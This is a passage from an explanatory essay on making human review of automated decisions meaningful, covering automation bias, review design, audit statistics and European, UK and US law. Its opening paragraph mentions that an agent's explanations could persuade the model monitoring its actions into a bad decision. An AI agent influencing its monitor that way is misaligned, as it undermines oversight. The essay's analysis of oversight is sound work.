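Reading the original notes takes the physician longer than reading a summary, but a summary from the model that made the recommendation may leave out the same facts that the model overlooked. Anthropic's engineers had a related worry about auto mode, where the agent's explanations could persuade the model that reviews its actions to make a bad decision. They therefore hide those explanations from the reviewing model, which did worse when they included them along with the results of the agent's earlier actions.

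The provisional view is a *cognitive forcing function*, a feature that makes people think before they can accept an answer. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three of these in 2021 with 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. One version asked for the person's own choice before showing the AI's, another made people wait for the AI's suggestion, and a third showed it only on request. People followed wrong suggestions less often with these designs than when they saw a suggestion and an explanation immediately. However, participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy demanding mental work.

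Forming a view first can also make people too attached to it. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether or not the AI was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. The insurer could reduce this risk by letting the physician record "unsure" and name the fact that would settle the matter. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a guide from the European Data Protection Supervisor, suggests asking for a prior decision only when the task isn't urgent.

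### Explanations and citations

A plausible explanation from the software can make a wrong recommendation more convincing. EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in written cases. They chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, concludes that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers.

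The same review reports that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify. This is a good argument for citations, which make checking quicker. A physician can check "No physiotherapy recorded (clinic notes, page 2)" in a few seconds, whereas "Low probability of benefit, based on symptom profile" gives her nothing to check. The assistant for default judgments in Los Angeles also gave citations, and law students who used it were faster and more accurate.

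Citations can mislead too. Every quotation may be genuine while the decisive fact is on a page the software didn't cite, and a reviewer who only follows the links will miss it. This is another reason for the physician to read the notes first, at least when the file is short enough.

### Making disagreement as easy as agreement

The physician should be able to change a request as well as approve or refuse it, for example by approving a scan of a different part of the spine if the clinic's doctor agrees. She may also need to ask for more facts, or pass the file to a neurologist or the medical director. If the screen offers only "accept" and "reject", a physician who needs one more fact has to guess, and it is easier to guess in line with the recommendation.

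Beck and colleagues' experiment suggests that accepting a recommendation and departing from it should take similar amounts of work. Many systems ask for a reason only when the reviewer departs from the recommendation, as the hospital drug alerts did, so a reviewer can agree with one click but has to write a paragraph to disagree. The insurer could require a short reason for every decision, including the ones that follow the software.

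If the provisional view and the reasons add three minutes to each case, the organisation with 600 escalated cases a day will need another 30 hours of review a day, or five reviewers on top of its 17. It could save some of this time by using the full procedure only where a wrong decision would be serious or hard to undo, and a shorter version elsewhere.

### Second reviewers and protected time

A second reviewer can work in sequence, checking the first one's decision, or in parallel, without seeing it. Suppose the software makes 100 wrong recommendations and either physician alone would catch 70. If they work in parallel and their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 91. If the second physician instead sees the first one's decisions and accepts half of them without proper review, she properly reviews only 15 of the 30 errors the first one missed. She catches about 10 of those, bringing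 the total to about 80. In practice, parallel review would also add fewer than 21 catches, because some errors are hard for everyone to spot.

The evidence on second reviewers is mixed. In Wolfe and colleagues' experiments, having two people search together didn't overcome the rare-target effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding test images with known answers, a form of seeded case, led to no more cancers being detected than having two people screen each image. Parallel review roughly doubles the cost and needs a procedure for disagreements, so it makes more sense for irreversible decisions than for back scans.

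*Protected time* is time for reading files that managers can't fill with other work. The main argument for it is that nobody can read a 55-page file in four minutes, whatever the screen looks like. But more time doesn't guarantee more attention. Wolfe and colleagues found that forcing searchers to slow down didn't help them, and Beck and colleagues found almost no simple correlation between time and accuracy. After Beck and colleagues adjusted for age, attitudes to AI and other factors, slower participants did catch more errors, though they also rejected more correct figures. An insurer should therefore guarantee physicians enough time to read the file, but not require them to spend a fixed number of minutes on it.

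### What the reviewer needs from the job

Faas and colleagues draw on a philosophical account by Sarah Sterz and others, in which a person can oversee a system effectively only if she has the power to intervene, enough knowledge to see when she should, control over her attention, and the intention to do the job properly. The insurer controls much of this. It can send scans of the back to physicians who treat backs, and it can show them examples of the software's past mistakes, which EDPS says can reduce automation bias.

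Reviewers must be able to refuse a result in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that got different amounts of help. Staff were formally allowed to change the result, but the EDPS reports that they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

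Employees may also side with their employer without being told to. An insurer's physician, for example, knows that scans cost her employer money. EDPS describes a 2025 study by the European Commission's research centre in which 1,400 professionals took part in experiments on hiring and lending. They were no more likely to follow recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias than from one that wasn't, and they tended to put the company's interests before fairness.

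The insurer therefore shouldn't penalise physicians for overriding the software often, or set a target for how many files they close in an hour. It shouldn't reward overrides either, since that would lead physicians to make unwarranted ones. It can still examine whether their overrides were sound.

Mixing reviewers who distrust AI with others who are enthusiastic about it seems safer than choosing only sceptics, particularly where two people review the same file. The sceptics in Beck and colleagues' experiment were more accurate, but they also rejected more correct figures, and fewer than half of the participants had answered the questions about their attitudes.

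### Two records of the same request

The table shows two ways in which the insurer might record its review of the warehouse worker's request. In both, the software recommends refusal.

| Part of the record | Weak entry | Sound entry |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Approve or deny? | Is an MRI scan of the lower back medically necessary for this patient now? (Deadline, code and signature checks passed.) |
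| Evidence read | File reviewed | Clinic notes, pages 1 to 4. No physiotherapy records on file. |
| Provisional view | None | 25 March, 10:04, before the recommendation appeared: "Unsure. The numbness may come from a compressed nerve. I can't find a strength test." |
| Recommendation | Deny | Refuse. Pain for five weeks (page 1), no physiotherapy (page 2), no weakness recorded (page 3). |
| First decision | Agree | Ask the clinic: "Is the numbness now constant? Can she lift the front of her foot against resistance?" |
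| New facts | None | Clinic's reply, 26 March: numbness constant since 21 March, foot weak when examined today. |
| Final decision | Denied | Approved, 26 March |
| Reasons | Not medically necessary. Does not meet criteria. | "Constant numbness with new weakness suggests growing pressure on a nerve. Waiting for physiotherapy could make the weakness permanent. The recommendation treated a missing strength test as a normal one." |
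| Reviewer | Reviewer 14 | Dr R. Pillai, spine specialist, with authority to approve or refuse |

Nobody could tell from the weak record whether the physician had read every page. With the sound record, a colleague can open page 3 and confirm that the clinic hadn't recorded a strength test. The colleague can also see that Dr Pillai had doubts before the software gave its opinion, if the system locks her provisional view once she enters it.

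A sound record could also end in a refusal. If the clinic had replied that the numbness had gone and the foot was strong, Dr Pillai could have refused the scan for now and cited that reply. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) criticizes research on forcing functions and explanations for focusing on the person using the software and neglecting the person subject to the decision. Specific reasons also help the patient, who could answer them if the numbness came back.

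A careful-looking record doesn't prove that the review was careful. A physician in a hurry could enter "unsure" as her provisional view in every case, or have a language model write her reasons after she has clicked "refuse". The question to the clinic is harder to fake because it has to be about something missing from that patient's notes.

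## Who answers for the decision and what the law counts as human review

The patient can see from Dr Pillai's name on the record whom to ask about the decision. Naming her makes her accountable only if she could have decided otherwise, she can give her real reasons, and somebody can make her or her employer correct a mistake.

A reviewer can meet one of these requirements and fail the others. For example, an employee may be able to explain the software's output but have no authority to depart from it. EDPS describes a similar failure at Ofqual, England's exams regulator, which used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020. About 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm, so its members could not reasonably answer for the results.

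### A letter that nobody read

In 2014 an Australian taxpayer named Pintarich owed the tax office $1,156,787.72, including about $335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to waive all the interest. An officer keyed some details into a template, and the system generated and sent a letter agreeing to accept $839,115.43, described as including interest, by 30 January 2015. The officer hadn't read the letter. Pintarich showed it to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office later said it had sent the letter in error and refused to waive most of the remaining interest.

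AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) explains that Pintarich argued the office had already used its power to waive the interest and could not use it again. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three judges agreed with his reading of the letter, but two ruled against him. They held that a decision to waive interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The officer had meant only to give Pintarich time to pay the tax while the office considered the interest. He also believed, wrongly, that he needed a senior officer's approval to waive more than $75,000. Because nobody had reached a conclusion about the interest, there was no decision, regardless of the letter's wording.

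Justice Kerr dissented. He would have asked whether the officer was doing his normal job and whether the letter would look like a decision to an outsider. He reasoned that if the officer had dictated a letter, got back the wrong text and signed it without checking, the office could hardly have disowned it. He also wrote that the expectation of human thought behind every decision "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". The High Court refused to hear a further appeal (The Tax Institute, 2018).

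The majority thought such mismatches would be rare, which Kerr doubted. His approach is fairer to the person who receives the letter, because she can't know what the officer was thinking. The majority's approach lets an agency benefit from its own failure to read what it sends. Parliament can prevent this by treating a program's output as an official's decision, as Australian social security law does. Pintarich might also have done better with a different argument. On appeal, his lawyers tried to claim that the letter was a contract, or a promise he had relied on, but the court ruled that they should have raised these claims at trial.

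### When European law treats a decision as automated

Pintarich lost because nobody had thought about his request, whereas European data protection law gives people extra rights when no human has considered their case. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

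The word "solely" leaves a loophole when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied her score. When she asked SCHUFA how it had scored her, it gave her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the details as trade secrets and said its customers made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise only the lender would have to explain the score, and it couldn't, because the agency held the details.

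The court didn't say how strong the reliance has to be. In SCHUFA's case, the German court that referred the question had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. If a European lender refused 97 of every 100 applicants with low scores, that would be evidence of heavy reliance but not proof, because the lender's staff might have read every file and found that the score was usually right. If the lender refused only 20 of every 100, heavy reliance would be much harder to show.

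A decision can still fall under Article 22 even if an employee is involved in it. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* describes a case brought by four Uber drivers whose accounts the company deactivated after its systems flagged suspected fraud. Uber said staff had reviewed the flags. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found the human involvement little more than symbolic, partly because Uber hadn't shown what qualifications or knowledge the reviewers had.

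### Whether Article 22 has changed

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus package, but the original wording is still in place in early December 2026. Under the proposal, a company could count an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) objects in *The Digital Omnibus and the stability of Europe's data governance framework* that the package weakens basic safeguards in the name of simplification.

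The Council, which represents the EU's governments, seems less interested in this change. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), from the digital rights group where Domínguez de Olazábal works, reports that an early Council draft appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a working paper from June, lists the draft's simplifications of the GDPR, and none of them concerns automated decisions. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks with the European Parliament will begin once the Parliament's members agree their own position.

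Another part of the proposal could matter more to people like the Uber drivers. It could let an employer resist a worker's request for her personal data if she wants it for something other than data protection, such as evidence for an employment dispute. Without those records, she would struggle to show that nobody really reviewed her case. In a separate case, six drivers used such requests to obtain information about how Uber's systems affected their work.

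### The AI Act's design duties

The EU's AI Act regulates high-risk systems even when a person makes the final decision. Under Article 14, the company that supplies such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

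These duties don't apply yet. According to Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment postponed them until 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* says the aim was to allow for delays in putting in place standards, guidance and the national authorities that will enforce the rules.

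### Employers who believed they were reviewing

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22. Organisations can now make most kinds of solely automated decision if they tell the people affected and let them object, ask for human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. A decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision".

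In *Meaningful human involvement*, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explains how it applies these words to recruitment. A person must have real influence over the decision before it takes effect, and the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Helping to design the software or set its weights doesn't count, because that happens long before anyone applies for the job. The ICO has also put draft guidance on the new rules out for consultation.

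Most of the employers the office contacted said their recruitment tools only supported decisions. These employers typically required hiring managers to look at candidates' scores on a dashboard and select by hand who advanced. But the office found that, in practice, employers were using the tools to make solely automated decisions. Employers couldn't consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on the scores when many people applied. The office also often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at low-scoring candidates.

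In the office's example, a tool marks each job candidate red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review every candidate, but she reads the green candidates' answers, looks at some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The green candidates therefore receive a human decision, while the red candidates receive an automated one. An employer that audited only successful applications would wrongly conclude that all its reviews were thorough.

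The office says employers can either make sure that every candidate gets meaningful human involvement or accept that the decisions are automated and provide the safeguards. It cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 UK recruitment and personnel staff reported making fully automated rejections.

### Two American tests

California's privacy regulations define human involvement in more detail than the UK Act does. They apply to businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing. Businesses already using it have until 1 January 2027 to comply. Human involvement counts only if the person knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision. A manager who studied every score but never opened an application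 would fail this test. Without human involvement, the business must give people notice, access to information about the decision and, with some exceptions, a way to opt out.

US regulation of clinical software instead depends partly on whether a professional could check the software's reasoning. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises clinicians isn't a medical device, so its maker doesn't need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Among other conditions, the software must let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on them. It also can't analyse medical images. A program that recommends a drug and shows the guideline and patient data behind the recommendation might qualify, but one that shows only a score probably wouldn't. Whether software counts as a device depends on what its maker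 intends it to do, so it doesn't become one just because a clinician never opens the guideline.

The table compares what the five tests require.

| Test | Knowledge | Authority | Timing | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Not defined in the article, but the Amsterdam court asked about it | Real power to affect the result | Before the decision, or afterwards if the person asks for intervention | How heavily the decision relied on the output |
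| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The system's limits, its output and automation bias | To disregard, reverse or stop | While the system is in use | The system's design, documentation and logs |
| UK, Article 22A | Competence to change the decision | Authority and discretion to change it | Before the decision takes effect | Real consideration of each person |
| California | How to interpret and use the output | To make or change the decision | While making the decision | Analysis of the output and other relevant information |
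| US clinical software | The basis for the recommendation | Assumed, because the clinician decides | Before acting on the recommendation | What the software shows and what it is for |

A tool's design can meet the legal requirements even when the way an employer uses it does not. Suppose a recruitment tool shows every candidate's answers, warns about its own weaknesses and has a large button for reversing rejections. Its supplier could meet Article 14 even if a manager never scrolls down to the candidates marked red, which would leave her employer making automated decisions under UK law. None of the tests requires proof that the reviewer catches mistakes, so a manager who read every page and had full authority could pass them and still be wrong as often as the software.

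### Oversight as a licence for bad software

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 laws, bills and guidance documents on such oversight, 20 of which restrict decisions made solely by automated means. The policies appeal to rights and dignity but rarely cite evidence that people can do what the policies ask of them. Green thinks this omission undermines the whole approach, and concludes from research on how people use algorithms that they mostly can't. An agency can then defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the person who checks it, so the policy makes the algorithm look safer without improving it.

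The claim about human ability is too broad for some tasks. In the Los Angeles experiment on default judgments, law students corrected most of their AI assistant's mistakes. But Green's complaint about the policies holds even if some reviewers do well, because an agency that hasn't tested its own reviewers doesn't know whether they do.

Newer rules address part of the criticism because they do not count approval without real scrutiny as human involvement. EDPS goes further and suggests that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, an organisation should presume that the process is automated. Its example is a tool that police in Durham, England, used to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers formally made the final decision but frequently followed the tool.

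Once a UK employer provides meaningful human involvement in a hiring decision, the decision falls outside the rules on automated decisions, and the candidate loses the right to contest it under those rules. She can still use other laws, such as those against discrimination. But if the tool scores people badly and a conscientious manager is only slightly better than the tool at spotting good candidates, she may have less protection than if the employer had treated the decision as automated.

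### The person nearest the machine

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that a human operator, such as a reviewer, can become a "moral crumple zone" when a system fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her account, the operator takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

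One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a control panel light made it appear closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the command to close the valve. The operators misread the situation, cut the flow of emergency cooling water, and took much of the blame. An insurance physician would be in a similar position if her screen showed "no weakness found" when the clinic had never tested for weakness.

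Sometimes the person supervising an automated system is at fault. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was streaming a television programme on her phone. US accident investigators blamed her inattention, but they also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and failing to guard against complacency. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber but charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. But her inattention was a predictable result of asking someone to watch a car that almost never required her to intervene.

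### Keeping responsibility with the organisation

Green would still allow algorithms and human review, but he wants an agency to justify in writing its decision to use an algorithm for high-stakes decisions. The justification would have to include evidence that the planned human oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The agency would have to publish it and get public approval before using the algorithm. If the algorithm is untrustworthy or unsuited to the task, the agency shouldn't use it, even with a person checking the results.

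Green's proposal puts the burden on people who can change the system, but it has drawbacks. An agency would need to run experiments before adopting even a modest improvement, and approval at the start can't show whether reviewers will still be paying attention two years later. Officials can also fill in a justification as mechanically as a reviewer clicks "agree". The case for the proposal is strongest where the people affected can't easily complain, as with Australian job seekers who didn't know that the law required an officer to consider their circumstances.

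The other reply to Elish is to keep legal liability with the organisation, as European data protection law largely does. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company can't avoid paying compensation under the GDPR merely by showing that an employee failed to follow its instructions. In the same year, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website's chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The passenger had relied on a machine's output, much as Pintarich had, but he sued over the misleading information and didn't need to show that anyone at the airline had made a decision.

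New EU rules also make manufacturers liable, without proof of negligence, for injuries and some property damage caused by defective software. Member states must have these rules in national law by 9 December 2026. A patient injured by a faulty program may be able to claim under them, but someone who only loses a job or a loan will have to claim under another law.

In the back scan case, each party should be responsible for what it controls. The supplier should answer for model defects that it hid or should have found. The insurer should answer to the patient for the result, and for its choice of software, its staffing and the instructions it gives physicians. Dr Pillai should answer for what she could control, such as whether she read the notes and gave honest reasons. If she invents a reason, the insurer can discipline her, but it should still have to put the patient's case right.

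Liability also affects how much the insurer spends on review. Suppose its software wrongly recommends refusal in 100 of the 1,000 files that physicians see each month. With four minutes a file they catch 40 of these errors, and with ten minutes they catch 70. The extra time comes to 100 hours, which costs $20,000. If the insurer has to pay $1,000 for every wrongful refusal, catching 30 more saves it $30,000, so the longer reviews are worth paying for. If the physicians are liable instead, the insurer saves $20,000 by keeping reviews at four minutes.

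But the insurer pays only when a patient claims. If one in ten does, catching the extra 30 errors saves $3,000, and four-minute reviews become the cheaper option again. Few patients challenge refusals, so a regulator also needs the power to make the insurer test its reviews even when nobody has complained.

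## Auditing whether the review works

A regulator testing the insurer's reviews will start with its records. If the insurer can't reproduce the information Dr Pillai had on 25 March, nobody can tell whether she judged the request well or was lucky.

### What to keep

*Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (2021), from ACUS, the federal body that advises US agencies on procedure, lists what an agency should record about each case: who decided it and who helped, which issues came up and how the agency resolved them, and what happened on any appeal. A decision made with software needs a fuller record.

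| Item | What it can show | What it can't prove |
|---|---|---|
| The file as it stood at the time | What the reviewer could have known | That the file was accurate, or that she read it |
| Versions of the rules and the model | Which other cases the same fault affected | That the rule or the model was right |
| The recommendation and when it appeared | Whether she followed it, and whether her own view came first | Whether it influenced her |
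| Pages opened, and for how long | Which pages she never opened | That she read the ones she did |
| The decision and her reasons | Claims that a colleague can check against the file | That these were her real reasons |
| Any later reversal | That somebody with authority disagreed, and why | That she was wrong on the evidence she had |

The insurer has to save a copy of the file as it stood at each decision. On 26 March the clinic wrote that the patient's numbness had become constant. If that note replaces the old one, an auditor will see that the software recommended refusal for a patient with constant numbness, and will wrongly blame the model for failing to account for a fact that was not yet in the file. The insurer should also store the recommendation itself, because the supplier may have replaced the model by the time anyone tries to run it again.

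Reading times are better evidence of a bad review than of a good one. A reviewer who spends nine seconds on a 40-page file can't have read it properly, but one who has it open for twelve minutes could have been on the phone for some of them. Times are more informative across many cases. At a symposium recorded in ACUS's *Managing Federal Agency Adjudication Programs* (2020), the law professor Melissa Wasserman described US patent examiners, who get about 10% to 15% less time per application with each promotion. As their time shrinks, they grant more patents, and the extra patents are more likely to be invalid.

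### Two reviewers who each override 2%

*Human review*, part of the audit guidance from the UK regulator ICO, asks organisations to log every override and the reasons for it. The log makes it easy to calculate how often each reviewer disagrees with the software, but that rate reveals little by itself. In the table, two physicians each review 1,000 recommendations, 30 of which are wrong.

| | Dr Adeyemi | Dr Brandt |
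|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 20 (2%) | 20 (2%) |
| Wrong recommendations corrected | 18 | 1 |
| Sound recommendations changed | 2 | 19 |
| Wrong decisions at the end | 14 | 48 |

The software alone would have made 30 mistakes. Dr Adeyemi more than halves that number and Dr Brandt adds 18, yet a dashboard of override rates would show the same rate for both. To tell them apart, someone has to check a sample of their decisions, including some where they agreed with the software. An audit of only the overrides would find Dr Adeyemi's two bad changes but miss the 12 errors she let through.

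An override rate of zero can be more informative. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that AI builds and tests, argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero isn't reviewing. This argument is convincing over 1,000 files, where a 3% error rate produces about 30 mistakes. It would be unfair over 20 files, because there is a 54% chance (0.97²⁰) that the software made no mistakes.

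### Deciding the same cases again

In a blind re-review, a second physician takes a random sample of closed files and decides each one without seeing the first decision or the software's recommendation. If she could see them, her agreement might only show that she had followed them.

Suppose she checks 300 files and finds no mistakes. The true error rate could still be above zero, because a random sample can miss rare errors. If a share q of all decisions is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen cases contain no error is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for q gives the 95% upper bound:

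q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n

For 300 clean cases the bound is 0.99%, so the insurer can claim an error rate "below about 1%". With 30 clean cases, it could claim only "below about 10%". One error among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses the same formula to work out when people can stop checking an AI's drafts. In one example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, and missing one wastes ten hours. Checking is no longer worthwhile once fewer than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. To establish that the rate is that low, people have to check 352 drafts without finding an error.

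The formula assumes that the second physician notices every mistake. If she notices only 70% of them and finds none in 300 cases, the upper limit on the error rate rises to about 1.4%.

She may also disagree with the first physician about what counts as a mistake. In a pilot for *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), ten clinicians rated the same 50 clinical AI decisions, all of which the researchers had already flagged as errors. Agreement, measured by a version of κ for more than two raters, was 0.28 on whether the decision contained an error, 0.16 on whether it could cause moderate or severe harm, and 0.04 on whether it was unacceptable. Using only flagged cases may have lowered these figures, since κ tends to be low when most answers are the same. Even so, one clinician's verdict is weak evidence that another's decision was wrong.

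The insurer could send each disagreement to a third physician and report cases where all the reviewers found an error separately from those where they split. Many splits may mean that the policy is unclear. Ho, Marcus and Ray (2021), in *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication*, cite two US disability judges in the same hearing office who granted 89% and 19% of claims. They caution that some variation is unavoidable when judges weigh facts independently, but a gap that wide is a good reason to look at both judges' files. Agreement is weak evidence if reviewers see the software's recommendation, since two physicians who always follow it will always agree.

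### Planting errors

Seeded cases avoid part of this problem because the auditor knows the right answer in advance. Airports have used them since around 2000. Threat-image projection software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The screener presses a button if she sees a threat, and the software then displays a message that the picture was artificial. If she lets the bag through, the message says that she missed a threat. Her supervisor gets a detection rate from ordinary shifts, during which the screener doesn't know which bags are tests.

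The insurer could take old files on which a panel of physicians agreed unanimously, change the names and dates, attach a wrong recommendation to each and put them in the queue. The system would have to intercept the reviewers' decisions on these files before any letter went out. The ICO suggests similar "mystery shopping" exercises, in which reviewers receive deliberately misleading information.

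If a physician catches 28 of 40 seeded errors, her detection rate is 70%, but 40 cases are few. The Wilson formula, a standard way of calculating an interval for a proportion p from n cases, is:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

If a reviewer catches 28 of 40 errors, the 95% confidence interval for her true catch rate runs from about 55% to 82%. If she catches 280 of 400, the interval narrows to between 65% and 74%.

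The detection rate also gives an estimate of how many real errors she missed. If she corrected 21 real errors in the same month, a 70% rate implies that there were about 30, of which she missed about nine. The estimate is about 17 missed at the lower end of the interval and about five at the upper end.

That estimate holds only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. People catch slips more easily than errors of interpretation, as in the emissions experiment, so an insurer that plants mostly wrong dates will get an estimate that is too high. Panels are also unanimous mainly on clear cases, so the test provides little information about close ones. The insurer must also plant some files with sound recommendations, because a physician who rejected everything would catch all 40 errors.

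One round of seeding is not enough, because reviewers change as they get used to the software. Wang and Baiocchi distinguish a *habituation effect*, the change in results between a person's first use of a tool and continued use, from a *skilling effect*, the change in how that person performs without the tool after relying on it. The insurer could check for habituation by repeating the test every few months, and for skilling effects by hiding the recommendation on some of the files. It should expect noisy results. For example, a fall from 32 errors caught out of 40 to 24 is close to the limit of what chance could plausibly produce.

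### Reversals on appeal

Appeals provide a check that the insurer doesn't have to arrange, but patients choose which decisions it covers. The table compares two invented insurers.

| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong refusals | 100 | 300 |
| Appeals | 50 | 10 |
| Refusals reversed | 40 | 4 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 80% | 40% |

Insurer B makes three times as many wrong refusals but has half the reversal rate, perhaps because its letters are confusing or its patients can't find a doctor to help them appeal. Neither figure covers wrongful approvals, which no patient would appeal.

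Decisions that nobody appeals can be just as flawed. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told the ACUS symposium that an internal review team at the Board of Veterans' Appeals found high error rates among them too. Reversals are still useful for finding clusters of similar errors. If nine of the last 12 reversals of an insurer's decisions depended on the same sentence in its policy, somebody should look at that sentence. But the people who made the decisions don't automatically learn from reversals. According to Ho, Marcus and Ray, the US Social Security Administration had learned by the early 2000s that cases came back on appeal for much the same reasons year after year, and that the judges had barely changed how they decided.

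### A quality programme that changed nothing

The Board of Veterans' Appeals hears cases from US veterans who disagree with a decision on their benefits, mostly disability benefits. A veteran who loses there can appeal to the Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims, which can reverse the decision or send it back. For years a team of the Board's staff attorneys checked a random sample of draft decisions, usually 5%. When they found a legal error, they wrote a memo so that the judge could correct the draft before issuing it.

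Because the drafts were chosen at random, the reviewed and unreviewed cases were otherwise alike on average. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) used this to test the programme on nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016. If the review worked, veterans should have appealed fewer of the reviewed decisions and the court should have sent fewer back, but neither happened. The sample was large enough to rule out all but very small effects.

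If judges had learned from the memos and improved all their decisions, the reviewed and unreviewed cases would have improved together, and the comparison would not have shown it. The court's results make such a broad improvement hard to believe. In *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, published by the Stanford research institute SIEPR, Ho and David Marcus report that when veterans appealed decisions the team had passed as error-free, the court reversed or returned three-quarters of them. For the same decisions, the team found inadequate reasoning at one-sixth of the court's rate.

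The team was lenient partly because it both corrected drafts and produced the accuracy rate that the Board reported to Congress, which ran between 91% and 95%. Every error the attorneys flagged made the Board look worse. Ho and colleagues conclude from internal records that the programme was probably ineffective by design, because meeting the target conflicted with correcting errors. David Ames, who used to run the team and co-wrote the study, says in SIEPR's *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system* that talented attorneys were "producing an essentially arbitrary number that glossed over quality problems".

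The problem was how the Board counted errors, not how many drafts it sampled. *VA Disability Benefits* (Curda, 2023), testimony from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that the Board was by then sampling about 300 drafts a month across its old and new appeals systems, enough to estimate each system's accuracy to within five percentage points. But the attorneys counted an error only if it was "undebatable" and both a majority of the team and its chief agreed on it. Suppose the court would find fault with 60 of every 100 decisions and the team flags ten of those. A bigger sample would measure the resulting 90% accuracy rate more precisely, but the Board would still issue the other 50 faulty decisions.

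Even when the team flagged an error, the judge could ignore the memo, and nobody tracked whether judges made the correction. According to follow-up on the web page for GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), the Board now gives judges ten days to state whether they will correct an error, and most agree to. As of early 2025, the Board hadn't finished a plan to study why the most common errors occur. It also rejected GAO's recommendation to study whether its judges are consistent with each other, citing the judges' independence.

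A similar conflict of interest affected the department's initial decisions on claims. Errors found in those decisions count against employees' performance ratings, and employees can ask local managers to reconsider an error finding. The VA inspector general's *Deficiencies in the Quality Review Team Program* (2020) found that this process did not promote objectivity and that managers had wrongly overturned some findings.

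The insurer could give the two jobs to separate teams. One would measure accuracy by deciding a random sample of cases again. It would use a written standard that it can't quietly relax, and report to someone who isn't responsible for the score. The other would help physicians correct and learn from their mistakes. The peer panel that reviewed doctors' exceptions to quality measures did this second job on a small scale.

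### Who gets the exceptions

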